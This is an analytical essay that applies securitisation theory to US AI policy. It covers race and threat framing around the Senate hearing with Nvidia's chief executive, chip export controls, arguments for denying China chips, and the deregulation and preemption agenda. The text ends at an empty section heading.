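# Race and threat framing in AI policy: securitisation, regulation and export controls

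## What securitisation theory says, and which AI policies it is applied to

In the study of international relations, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gave the theory its standard form, and scholars have since used it to study migration, epidemics, climate change, computer networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

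AI policy is an obvious subject for securitisation theory, since politicians in Washington describe AI as a race against China that the country must not lose, and the US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. These two facts don't show that the language produced the restrictions, because governments also tighten or relax export rules in response to lobbying, scandals, or the need for something to trade in negotiations. Securitisation theory provides precise terms for asking whether talk of races and threats changes policy or only accompanies decisions that officials made for other reasons, but its method for finding out is much less precise.

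### The Copenhagen account

Wæver and several collaborators are known as the Copenhagen School because they worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. They argued that a problem becomes a security problem when someone with standing declares it to be one and their audience agrees. The older tradition had instead treated threats as facts about the world, chiefly a rival's armed forces and intentions.

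They borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats the 1998 book's examples of betting, making a promise and naming a ship. On this account, a minister who calls a problem a matter of national survival is both describing the problem and claiming the right to deal with it by unusual means.

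Securitisation begins when a *securitising actor*, usually someone whose office carries authority on security, presents something as an *existential threat* to a *referent object*. The referent object is the thing supposedly in danger, such as a state, a way of life or humanity. An existential threat is a danger to its survival, which therefore outranks other issues. The actor makes this claim, called a *securitising move*, to an *audience*, the people whose acceptance it needs, who may be legislators, officials or voters. If they accept it, the actor is free to take an *extraordinary measure*, an action that bypasses the usual rules of debate, disclosure or legal process. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, lists some of the powers that acceptance can confer: claiming budgets, withholding information, launching military operations and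 suspending civil liberties.

Buzan and his co-authors wrote in their 1998 book that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The argument for treating it as a threat only had to resonate enough to make possible emergency steps that would otherwise have been impossible, whether or not the government then took them. The word "otherwise" makes this a causal claim, because it implies that the steps would not be possible without the speech.

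The definition does not depend on whether the danger is real. In most countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet governments deal with them through traffic law. A scholar who describes chip exports as securitised is saying that people came to treat them as a matter of survival, not that the chips are harmless in Chinese hands. Many of these scholars are still wary of securitisation. Wæver warned that power holders can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it. In work on HIV/AIDS that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss, Stefan Elbe found a dilemma: the security label brought attention and money, but it also threatened to move the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services.

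### Senator Scott's opening statement

Senator Tim Scott's statement of 3 December 2026 has nearly all the parts. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes it in full. Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the committee, whose work includes export controls. The hearing notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage* (2026), lists Jensen Huang as the only witness. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the most advanced AI chips. Senators wanted to know how those chips were reaching China despite US restrictions, and about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling.

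Scott is the securitising actor, and he opens by saying that national security is government's one preeminent function. The referent object is the country's sovereignty and security, which he calls the only indispensable matter. Elsewhere he speaks of preserving "our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". A strict reader of the 1998 book would fault the mention of dominance, because a country can lose its dominance and still survive.

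Scott is less clear about the existential threat than his tone suggests. He describes a global race that will have a winner and says, "Losing this race is not an option," but he does not say what would happen to the United States if it lost. He also leaves unclear who poses the threat. He dismisses the question of whether China is a competitor or an adversary, and his harshest criticism is of an American company that he says may have put profit before patriotism. He is explicit about urgency, though, and describes the danger to national security as ongoing.

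Scott demands no clearly extraordinary measure. He says that if advanced chips are going to China, the door must be slammed and locked and the key thrown away, but in substance he is demanding that companies obey existing controls, and he also appeals to the rule of law. He requires Nvidia to preserve its documents and Huang to answer questions, which congressional committees routinely require of companies. He hints at more only when he asks whether such firms can be trusted "without perpetual oversight".

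The remaining element is the audience's acceptance, which a transcript of Scott's speech cannot confirm. He tells his listeners that the two parties are "of one mind", but he is the person seeking that acceptance. Taken alone, the speech is therefore only a securitising move. To call it a securitisation, we would need to know who had to agree, whether they did, and what they then allowed.

Reactions that week showed considerable agreement about the danger but less about what to do. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met one American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the country, but she also blamed the Trump administration for failing to enforce the controls. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) carried a statement by John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist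 Party, accusing Nvidia of endangering "America's lead in the AI race". Huang agreed that export compliance is essential to national security and maintained that Nvidia had complied. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. A subpoena is forceful but is an ordinary tool of oversight. Whether the hearing also helped the chip bills then before Congress is a separate question.

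Scott had framed AI differently at a hearing six months earlier, in June. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability* (2026), he spoke of AI's opportunities and risks, lower everyday costs and help for small businesses, with keeping ahead of China as one item among several. Between the two hearings, Huang lost his post and regained it, and the smuggling allegations became a scandal. Crediting the December language with a later change in policy would therefore require separating its effect from that of the scandal.

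### Audience, routine and risk

Thierry Balzacq's revision of the theory starts from a tension in the original, which treats saying "security" as an act in itself, like saying "I promise", but also requires the audience to agree. If the words were enough, the audience's agreement would be unnecessary. If agreement is required, the words do nothing by themselves, and it matters who speaks, to whom and in what circumstances. Balzacq's version centres on the audience and its circumstances. In it, an actor uses metaphors, images, stereotypes and policy tools that already mean something in a particular setting to bring an audience to a shared sense of vulnerability. In this view, context helps determine which claims sound plausible and which speakers get a hearing.

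The governments of Vietnam and Indonesia, for example, both tried to present avian flu as a security threat. Curley and Herington, as summarised by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, found that Vietnam's centralised state met little resistance. In Indonesia, where power is dispersed, local administration repeatedly frustrated Jakarta's effort.

It also matters which audience one means. Paul Roe's study of the 2003 Iraq war found that Tony Blair never won the moral support of the British public but could go to war with Parliament's formal mandate alone. The 2016 review therefore directs researchers to the "enabling audience", the people who empower somebody to act. For a statute on chip exports, that normally means majorities in both houses of Congress and the president. For a new rule under an existing statute, it may be a small number of officials in the Commerce Department and the White House,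 in which case a senator's speech may be addressed to people who have no say in the decision. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, still rank the audience first among the parts of the theory that need development.

Scholars of what is loosely called the Paris School object to the focus on politicians' speeches. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) argued that it neglects everyday practice and the physical and technical conditions that make security measures possible. Border guards, intelligence analysts and licensing officers carry out much of security policy using databases and watch lists, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Tugba Basaran's research on airport waiting zones found that governments had created these seemingly exceptional places through ordinary laws. If so, the presence of an exceptional measure is a poor test of whether securitisation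 has happened.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department may issue export rules without first inviting the public comment that most federal regulations require, and courts have little power to review them. This looks like an extraordinary measure under the Copenhagen definition, since it bypasses the usual rules of debate. Yet Congress wrote the bypass into permanent law, and officials use it routinely. An analyst who looks only for dramatic breaks with normal procedure could miss most of what the department does.

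Olaf Corry revised the theory by distinguishing threats from risks in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), an article about climate change. A threat causes harm directly, so the response is to defend against it. A risk is a set of conditions under which harm could arise, so the response is to govern those conditions, with precautions and without an end date. Corry thought writers on risk conflated these two logics when they claimed, as was then common, that risk had become the new security and was spreading exceptional measures to merely potential dangers.

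Corry's distinction changes how to interpret apparent failures of securitisation. During the 1990s, people made many alarming claims about computer attacks on the United States, but hardly anyone called for extraordinary measures. Myriam Dunn Cavelty counted this as failed securitisation because the countermeasures relied on risk analysis and on private companies guarding their own infrastructure. In Corry's terms, officials were acting on a different logic.

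### Threat, risk, ordinary politics and race

*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-way distinction of this kind, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts it to American texts on AI.

| Framing | Grammar | What it calls for | What it justifies | AI text of this type |
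|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Defence against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
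| Ordinary politics | A matter that people can measure and adjust | The greatest benefit, weighed against other goods | Trade-offs | A 2024 State Department statement on AI |

The two researchers coded 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The National Security Commission, which Congress set up to advise it and the president, referred to China 696 times. Passages about militarisation made up 10.67% of the codings in its report and 1.60% of those in Biden's order, while passages about regulation made up 3.34% and 20.32%.

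These figures confirm that the two documents use different vocabularies, but they are weaker evidence of what the writers wanted. A briefing from the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office that explains issues to legislators, scored 43.7% on militarisation, far above the commission. Its subject was AI and national security, so it could hardly have avoided military terms. A document that describes an arms race can have much the same word counts as one that calls for it.

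The referent object can also be larger than a state, in which case it is usually humanity as a whole. Scholars call this macrosecuritisation. One example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between countries in which one wins and the others lose, does not fit any row of the table. The speaker fears coming second to a rival, even one that is not about to attack. That harm is relative, whereas a threat or a risk would be bad for a country even if it had no competitors. People who use race framing typically demand speed, while threat framing tends to support stopping something and risk framing tends to support taking care. In ordinary politics, speed is weighed against other goods, but a speaker who says the country must win has usually refused in advance to weigh it.

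People who agree that there is a race can still disagree about nearly every policy. The premise that America must stay ahead can support withholding chips from China, selling more chips abroad so that other countries build on American technology, subsidising data centres, or scrapping safety rules that slow developers down. Race framing becomes a securitising move when the speaker treats second place as a danger to survival. Scott comes close to this when he moves from a "global race" to "a global battle this country must win".

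### The policies in question

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of the rules for commercial technology, including AI chips, and decides on licence applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that may not receive specified items without a licence. Officials often review applications for these licences with a presumption of refusal.

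Preemption means that federal law displaces US state law. Congress can override particular state rules or bar states from regulating a subject, and federal agencies can do the same where Congress has given them the power. A president generally cannot preempt state AI laws by executive order alone.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is difficult to define in law, so rule-makers have often relied on the amount of computation used to train a model instead. For example, Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold like this does not adjust as the frontier moves with each generation of models.

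Export controls are at best loosely tied to a threat framing, preemption to a race framing, and rules for frontier models to a risk framing. Some of these policies need no securitisation at all. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that making developers report on their training and test results, as Biden's order did, resembles standard practice in the drug and aviation industries. They think a regime in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every system above some level of capability would probably need a securitisation first.

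The reporting rule was an ordinary requirement, but Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a national defence statute from the Korean War, because Congress had passed no AI law that he could use. A measure can therefore have ordinary content but rest on national defence powers, so an analyst has to look at both.

### Telling a cause from an accompaniment

It is hard to show that a framing caused a policy. Buzan and his co-authors asked for "enough resonance" but offered no way to measure it. Nicole Jackson, writing about trafficking in Central Asia, suggested treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience had accepted the threat. That risks circular reasoning, because acceptance cannot explain the new policy if the policy is the evidence of acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add that researchers have mostly studied successful cases, and that nobody has established whether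 an audience must accept the threat, the proposed response or both. Those who reacted to Scott's statement shared a sense of alarm but disagreed about remedies, so it is unclear whether they count as having accepted the framing.

Some theorists would reply that they never offered a causal theory. They want to understand how a policy became thinkable, and leave it to others to explain why a government chose it. This position is reasonable, but saying that a speech made a policy possible implies that the policy would not have been possible without it, and evidence can bear on that. The method that has attracted the most interest is process-tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to find the mechanism behind it. For AI policy, this work consists of four tests.

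If controls tighten when officials talk of threats and loosen when they talk of markets, the framing may be influencing policy. Framing that stays the same while policy changes cannot explain those changes. Even when the two vary together, they may share a cause. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that defence and security bodies tend to write about threats, and executive departments about risks. An agency's mandate could produce both its vocabulary and its measures, so that the two move together although neither causes the other. Following one body over time is therefore safer than comparing several.

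Evidence that decision-makers relied on a threat claim can come from memoranda, minutes, testimony, findings in statutes and the explanations that agencies publish with their rules. Public explanations deserve the least weight, because officials who want a measure for some other reason have a strong motive to cite national security, especially where doing so gives them extra legal powers. Private papers from before the decision deserve more weight. The design of a measure is also evidence, since a control is easier to attribute to a threat when its limits match the supposed danger than when its exemptions match a company's sales.

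Commercial interest, bargaining and events are rival explanations to framing, and each makes different predictions. Warren's statement in Hendrix's transcript points to commercial interest. She alleged that Huang had lobbied chip provisions out of the previous year's defence bill, and cited a $25 million pledge from Nvidia towards Trump's ballroom. These are an opponent's accusations and do not establish that a deal was made, but they suggest looking for policy that changes with money and access while speeches about national security stay the same. If bargaining with Beijing is the better explanation, controls should loosen around summits and trade talks. If events are, action should follow a scandal or a technical surprise, whoever is speaking. Events are the hardest rival to separate from framing, because a shock often gives a securitising actor an opening.

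Showing that an audience changed its mind requires a measurement before and after, such as votes that legislators reversed, repeated polls, or experiments in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups. Scott said the parties were of one mind. If that was true before he spoke, he persuaded nobody on the committee. The measurement also has to cover the people with the power to decide, as Blair's experience with Parliament and the public shows. A framing that changes no minds can still matter if it gives officials acceptable grounds for something they already wanted to do. Showing that would require evidence that they could not have done it on other grounds.

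## The case that the threat justifies denying China chips

People who want to keep advanced AI chips out of China think the danger exists whether or not politicians talk about it. They believe powerful AI could let the Chinese Communist Party overpower other countries and make its rule at home permanent, and that chips are the input the United States and its allies can most easily withhold.

The National Security Commission on AI took a milder line in its final report of 2021. The chapter *Technology Protection* called for export controls that would "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" in technologies with defence uses. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse almost all licences to sell China high-end lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It proposed only reporting requirements and controls on particular end uses for AI chips,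 to stop American chips being used in human rights abuses. A commission official said the first strategy was to "run faster" than China's chip industry, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* (2021).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the United States should not sell the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The ban is part of a strategy he has called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains the lead in powerful AI and uses it to defend itself and contain autocracies. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark,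 who thinks the strategy is against American interests, traces the name to Amodei and the research organisation RAND.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already written in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the superintelligence he expected to follow. AGI here means AI that matches the best humans at every intellectual task. The quotation comes from the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

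Gregory Allen helped develop AI weapons at the Defense Department and now runs a technology analysis firm. In the week of Huang's Senate testimony, he said that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had already reached China and that some were at military AI research organisations. NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) reports that he also said the US and Chinese governments both consider the technology "foundational to the future of military superiority".

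### The argument and its premises

Put together, these writers' case has five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it great military and economic power.
2. An early lead may become a lasting one.
3. Computing power is the bottleneck in building such AI.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of computing power.
5. Nobody can undo a rival's gain afterwards.

Someone who accepts all five claims will think it safer to refuse a sale than to allow it. A country that wrongly withholds chips loses revenue but can start selling later, while the harm from wrongly selling them may be impossible to undo. The argument therefore doesn't require certainty about how powerful AI will become.

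The most extreme form of a lasting lead is a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining this as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei described how chips could lead to something close to this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model near the American frontier at lower cost. If China obtained millions of chips, he argued, both countries would have powerful AI, and China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then make their lead durable, because AI systems can help build better ones.

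### Which premises rest on evidence

There is evidence for a modest version of the claim about military power. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The stronger claim, that AI will be decisive, is a forecast. Aschenbrenner supports it with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. That follows only if AI compresses decades of military research into a few years, which is disputed.

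China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, for example by locating submarines so that an attacker could destroy them before they launch. Amodei lists similar possibilities and concedes that they may not be feasible, but concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others.

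The lasting lead is also a forecast, although the process that might produce it has begun. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. This shows that AI speeds up part of the work, but a leader pulls away only if it gains more from the speedup than its followers do. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is not yet a runaway advantage. It says China has stayed close through smuggled chips, the use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, a lead in AI is easier to copy than the premise of a lasting lead suggests.

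Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", but Aschenbrenner, who praised the export controls, thought China could get by with its own chips. It could already make them on a 7-nanometre process, the same generation of manufacturing as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse for the money. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest projects, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He worried more that Chinese spies would steal algorithms and finished models from American laboratories, which chip controls would not prevent.

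The evidence since then favours Amodei, though not conclusively. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of computing power is a chief constraint and that export controls are the cause. The executives have some reason to say this because they want to buy the chips, but officials in Beijing have the opposite incentive and tend to call the controls futile.

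The best-supported premise is that the United States and its allies control the chip supply. The leading chip designers are American, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands provide most of the manufacturing, memory and machinery. Controlling where the chips end up is harder. In January 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. Since then federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Together, the charges and Allen's estimate of billions suggest that smuggling has passed the level Amodei thought easy to conceal. Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales, not remote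 use.

The premise that nobody can undo a rival's gain is part fact and part forecast. Once a Chinese laboratory has chips, the United States can't recall them or erase what the laboratory learned by using them. The forecast is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Aschenbrenner reasons that past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, while robotic forces would always obey. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has seen it operate on that scale.

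In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Dubach reviewed the predictions in *Situational Awareness* and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. He noted that Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls had followed instead.

### Real threats and dual-use technology

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique that draws on securitisation theory, calls Aschenbrenner's account "performative" rather than descriptive. It argues that he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival.

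People who favour denial can reply that describing something as a threat doesn't make it any less real, which securitisation theory itself accepts. Amodei's talk of an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead is therefore not evidence that he is wrong. He bases the claim on China's position as second in AI, its autocratic government and its existing use of AI surveillance against Uyghurs, and he says he wishes he believed the arguments on the other side. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

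This reply works better for Amodei than for Aschenbrenner. Talk of a race could help to start one even if the danger is real. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the party had yet to "wake up" to AGI. If so, a loud American campaign to win the race might alert the party to AGI. Amodei relies mainly on what China could do with powerful AI, which depends less on whether its leaders have already decided to race.

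AI is a dual-use technology, which is a further reason to treat the threat as real. Dual-use technologies have both civil and military applications, and AI's are unusually hard to separate. The commission observed that many of the AI components most critical to national security are also commonplace in business. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack, and the same skill helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that a government controlling such a model could put new abilities to military use within weeks. Even a buyer's sincere promise to use chips only for civilian work would therefore offer little protection.

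But if officials can't separate military from civilian uses, they can't withhold only the military ones. Amodei says he wants to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, yet a ban on chips restricts both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium that states control to stop the spread of bombs. Critics of the comparison reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Denying a country chips therefore disrupts ordinary life there far more than denying it bomb material does. Dual use alone would also justify restricting almost anything an army finds useful, so the case for singling out chips still depends on the bottleneck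 and on the size of the advantage.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Opponents of denial argue that it gives China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that US restrictions had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American chip-making tools. Chinese manufacturers were replacing American suppliers with domestic and third-country ones, which cost the American companies revenue that would have paid for research. If this is right, wrongly refusing a sale is harder to correct than supporters of denial assume, because the Chinese industry that grew up under the controls would remain after the United States lifted them.

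Some supporters of controls accept part of this. In the Hudson Institute report *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* (2025), Turkel said that China had accelerated domestic chip production in response to the restrictions. The US Commerce Department had said that Huawei could not make 7-nanometre chips at scale for its Mate 60 phones, but Huawei then sold at least 30 million of the phones.

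The usual answer is that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Another CSIS study, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, found that China's ambition to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment began long before the United States expanded its controls. The Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and a large state fund for chipmaking also came before that expansion. An unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling China more chips would not make it a weaker competitor.

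Both sides may be correct, because controls can make Chinese companies try harder while depriving them of the machines they need to succeed. In May 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines and could not mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Allen also said in December that China had difficulty reproducing advanced American chips.

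These are projections cited by an interested party, and they cover only one Chinese company. They also measure Huawei against a fast-growing rival. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would still fall from 4% to 2%. The figures therefore don't rule out that controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking, but they make it unlikely that any speed-up has so far made up for China's lost access to American chips.

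Export controls could push China to build a stronger chip industry of its own, but how much that matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period falls within those years, so a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s would come too late to decide the outcome. Someone who expects the decisive advances to take decades should worry much more that the controls will create a competitor.

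### Would the lead buy safety?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner also present denial as a way to make AI safer. Amodei calls the lead a "buffer" that democracies can use to build AI more carefully while still staying ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, American developers could pause for six months at a dangerous stage to check that they could control their systems, but with a two-month lead they would have no margin. This has some theoretical support. In one model that Hatz reviews, which combines features of arms races and patent races, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

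The objection is that the United States may use its lead to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the race as its supporters see it, in a table of payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters, and it makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does. If chip controls take China out of the race, the United States can hold back and get 3 without risking 0, but it still gets 4 by racing. On these payoffs, a secure lead removes the danger of holding back but gives the United States no reason to do so. That reason has to come from fear of an accident, which the table leaves out, or from law.

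The slowdown from safety rules is probably not the main obstacle to adopting them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the rules under discussion would reduce American progress by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. American companies are also racing each other, however, and a lead over China does not slow that race. Amodei wants a common legal framework to manage it, but he says American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals because there is so much money to be made.

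The lead may also be shorter than it looks. In work on the Manhattan Project summarised by Hatz, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past even the secrecy of the wartime bomb programme. He concluded that developers should not leave safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind.

Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 shows how easily the safety argument can be left out. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which would be odd if developers were giving up much of it to be cautious. The paper says the lead would give democracies time to set rules. Its three recommendations are to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, and none would require an American developer to use that time.

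## The case that winning means fewer rules and more exports

Officials in the second Trump administration also believe that the United States is in a race with China, but they want to win it by regulating AI developers lightly and selling American technology to as much of the world as possible. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sets out this programme and has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

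The three men wrote more about the rewards of winning than the dangers of losing. They promised a golden age of prosperity and called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". In his epigraph, Trump came closer to threat framing by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. A month earlier, Sacks had told a conference that losing would change the balance of power "in a very unfavorable way", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. His warning was serious but milder than Aschenbrenner's, which concerned the survival of the free world.

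The programme combines arguments for deregulation and for exports, and a person can accept either one alone. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted American chips distributed very broadly abroad. She also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set domestic standards for AI.

### Rules as a handicap

OpenAI made the deregulation argument in March 2025, after the White House asked for ideas for the plan. Its submission listed "regulatory arbitrage", which normally means profiting from the difference between two sets of rules, among China's strategic advantages (OpenAI, 2025). American states were writing their own AI laws, some modelled on the European Union's. OpenAI argued that states could enforce these laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, leaving American companies with costs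 that their rivals escaped. OpenAI thought the American lead was already narrow and shrinking, so even a small disadvantage could matter.

OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. It proposed that developers volunteer to work with a federal office that would test models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress. It applied the same reasoning to copyright, arguing that Chinese developers would train on protected works whatever the law said, so restricting American developers would handicap them and do little for authors.

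Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on the same theme in May 2025. In the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, explained how differing state laws could slow a company down. If states define the same activity differently, he wrote, a company may have to design different products for different states, and newer companies suffer most. This is a good argument for one national law, but it doesn't show that the law should be light, because a strict one would also replace the differing state laws.

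Cruz based his case for light rules on history. He said that Congress and President Clinton had barely regulated the early internet, and American technology companies had boomed. Europe had regulated heavily, and the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, was now more than 50% larger. Only 6% of global funding for AI startups went to companies in the EU.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Cruz attributed the growth gap to both technology and shale gas, and internet policy had nothing to do with shale. The EU's AI Act cannot explain much of the funding gap either, because its first provisions took effect only in February 2025. Europe's older data rules may have contributed, but so may its smaller pools of venture capital and its many languages. The internet precedent also had drawbacks. When another senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the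 internet age had done a good job of protecting children, he replied, "I would say not particularly."

Under the Action Plan, federal agencies were to find and repeal rules that hindered AI. They were also to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, without interfering with "prudent" state laws. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states had 1,200 different AI laws (Fortune, 2026).

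### What the rules cost

Cruz asked his witnesses how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The other three agreed or warned of delay and friction, and none of the four put a figure on the harm. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, then said he didn't think anybody on the committee was proposing such a system. Altman told him that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", although he feared policy could go too far.

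Cruz's example of the danger was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he likened to a state vehicle-licensing office for AI models. He said it had been overwhelmingly defeated, but both houses of the legislature passed it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but they would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

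Rules of that kind look cheap next to the other costs of frontier AI. Microsoft told the committee that it was spending over $80 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure. If a company of that size employed 200 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $100 million, or about 0.125% of that sum. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion would slow American progress by 1–2%, which is higher but still small. A startup couldn't afford to spend $100 million on compliance, but it also wouldn't be training a model that costs that much.

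Defenders of deregulation can answer that they care more about time than money. If the best American models are only several months ahead of China's, a three-month wait for approval would use up much of the lead. This is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which need not delay a release.

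Waiting for permission is a bigger problem in construction. At the hearing, Senator Tim Sheehy asked each witness to say in five words or fewer what they needed from the government to win. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, began with "More electricians." Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large things, and Altman asked for help with the supply chain and "sensible policy". Sacks thought electricity was the one area where China was ahead, since it had doubled its grid in a decade while America's barely grew. The Action Plan's proposals for faster permits address a delay that companies described. People who speak of "red tape" tend to group those permits with safety rules for models, though there is much less evidence that safety rules cause delays.

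### China's rules

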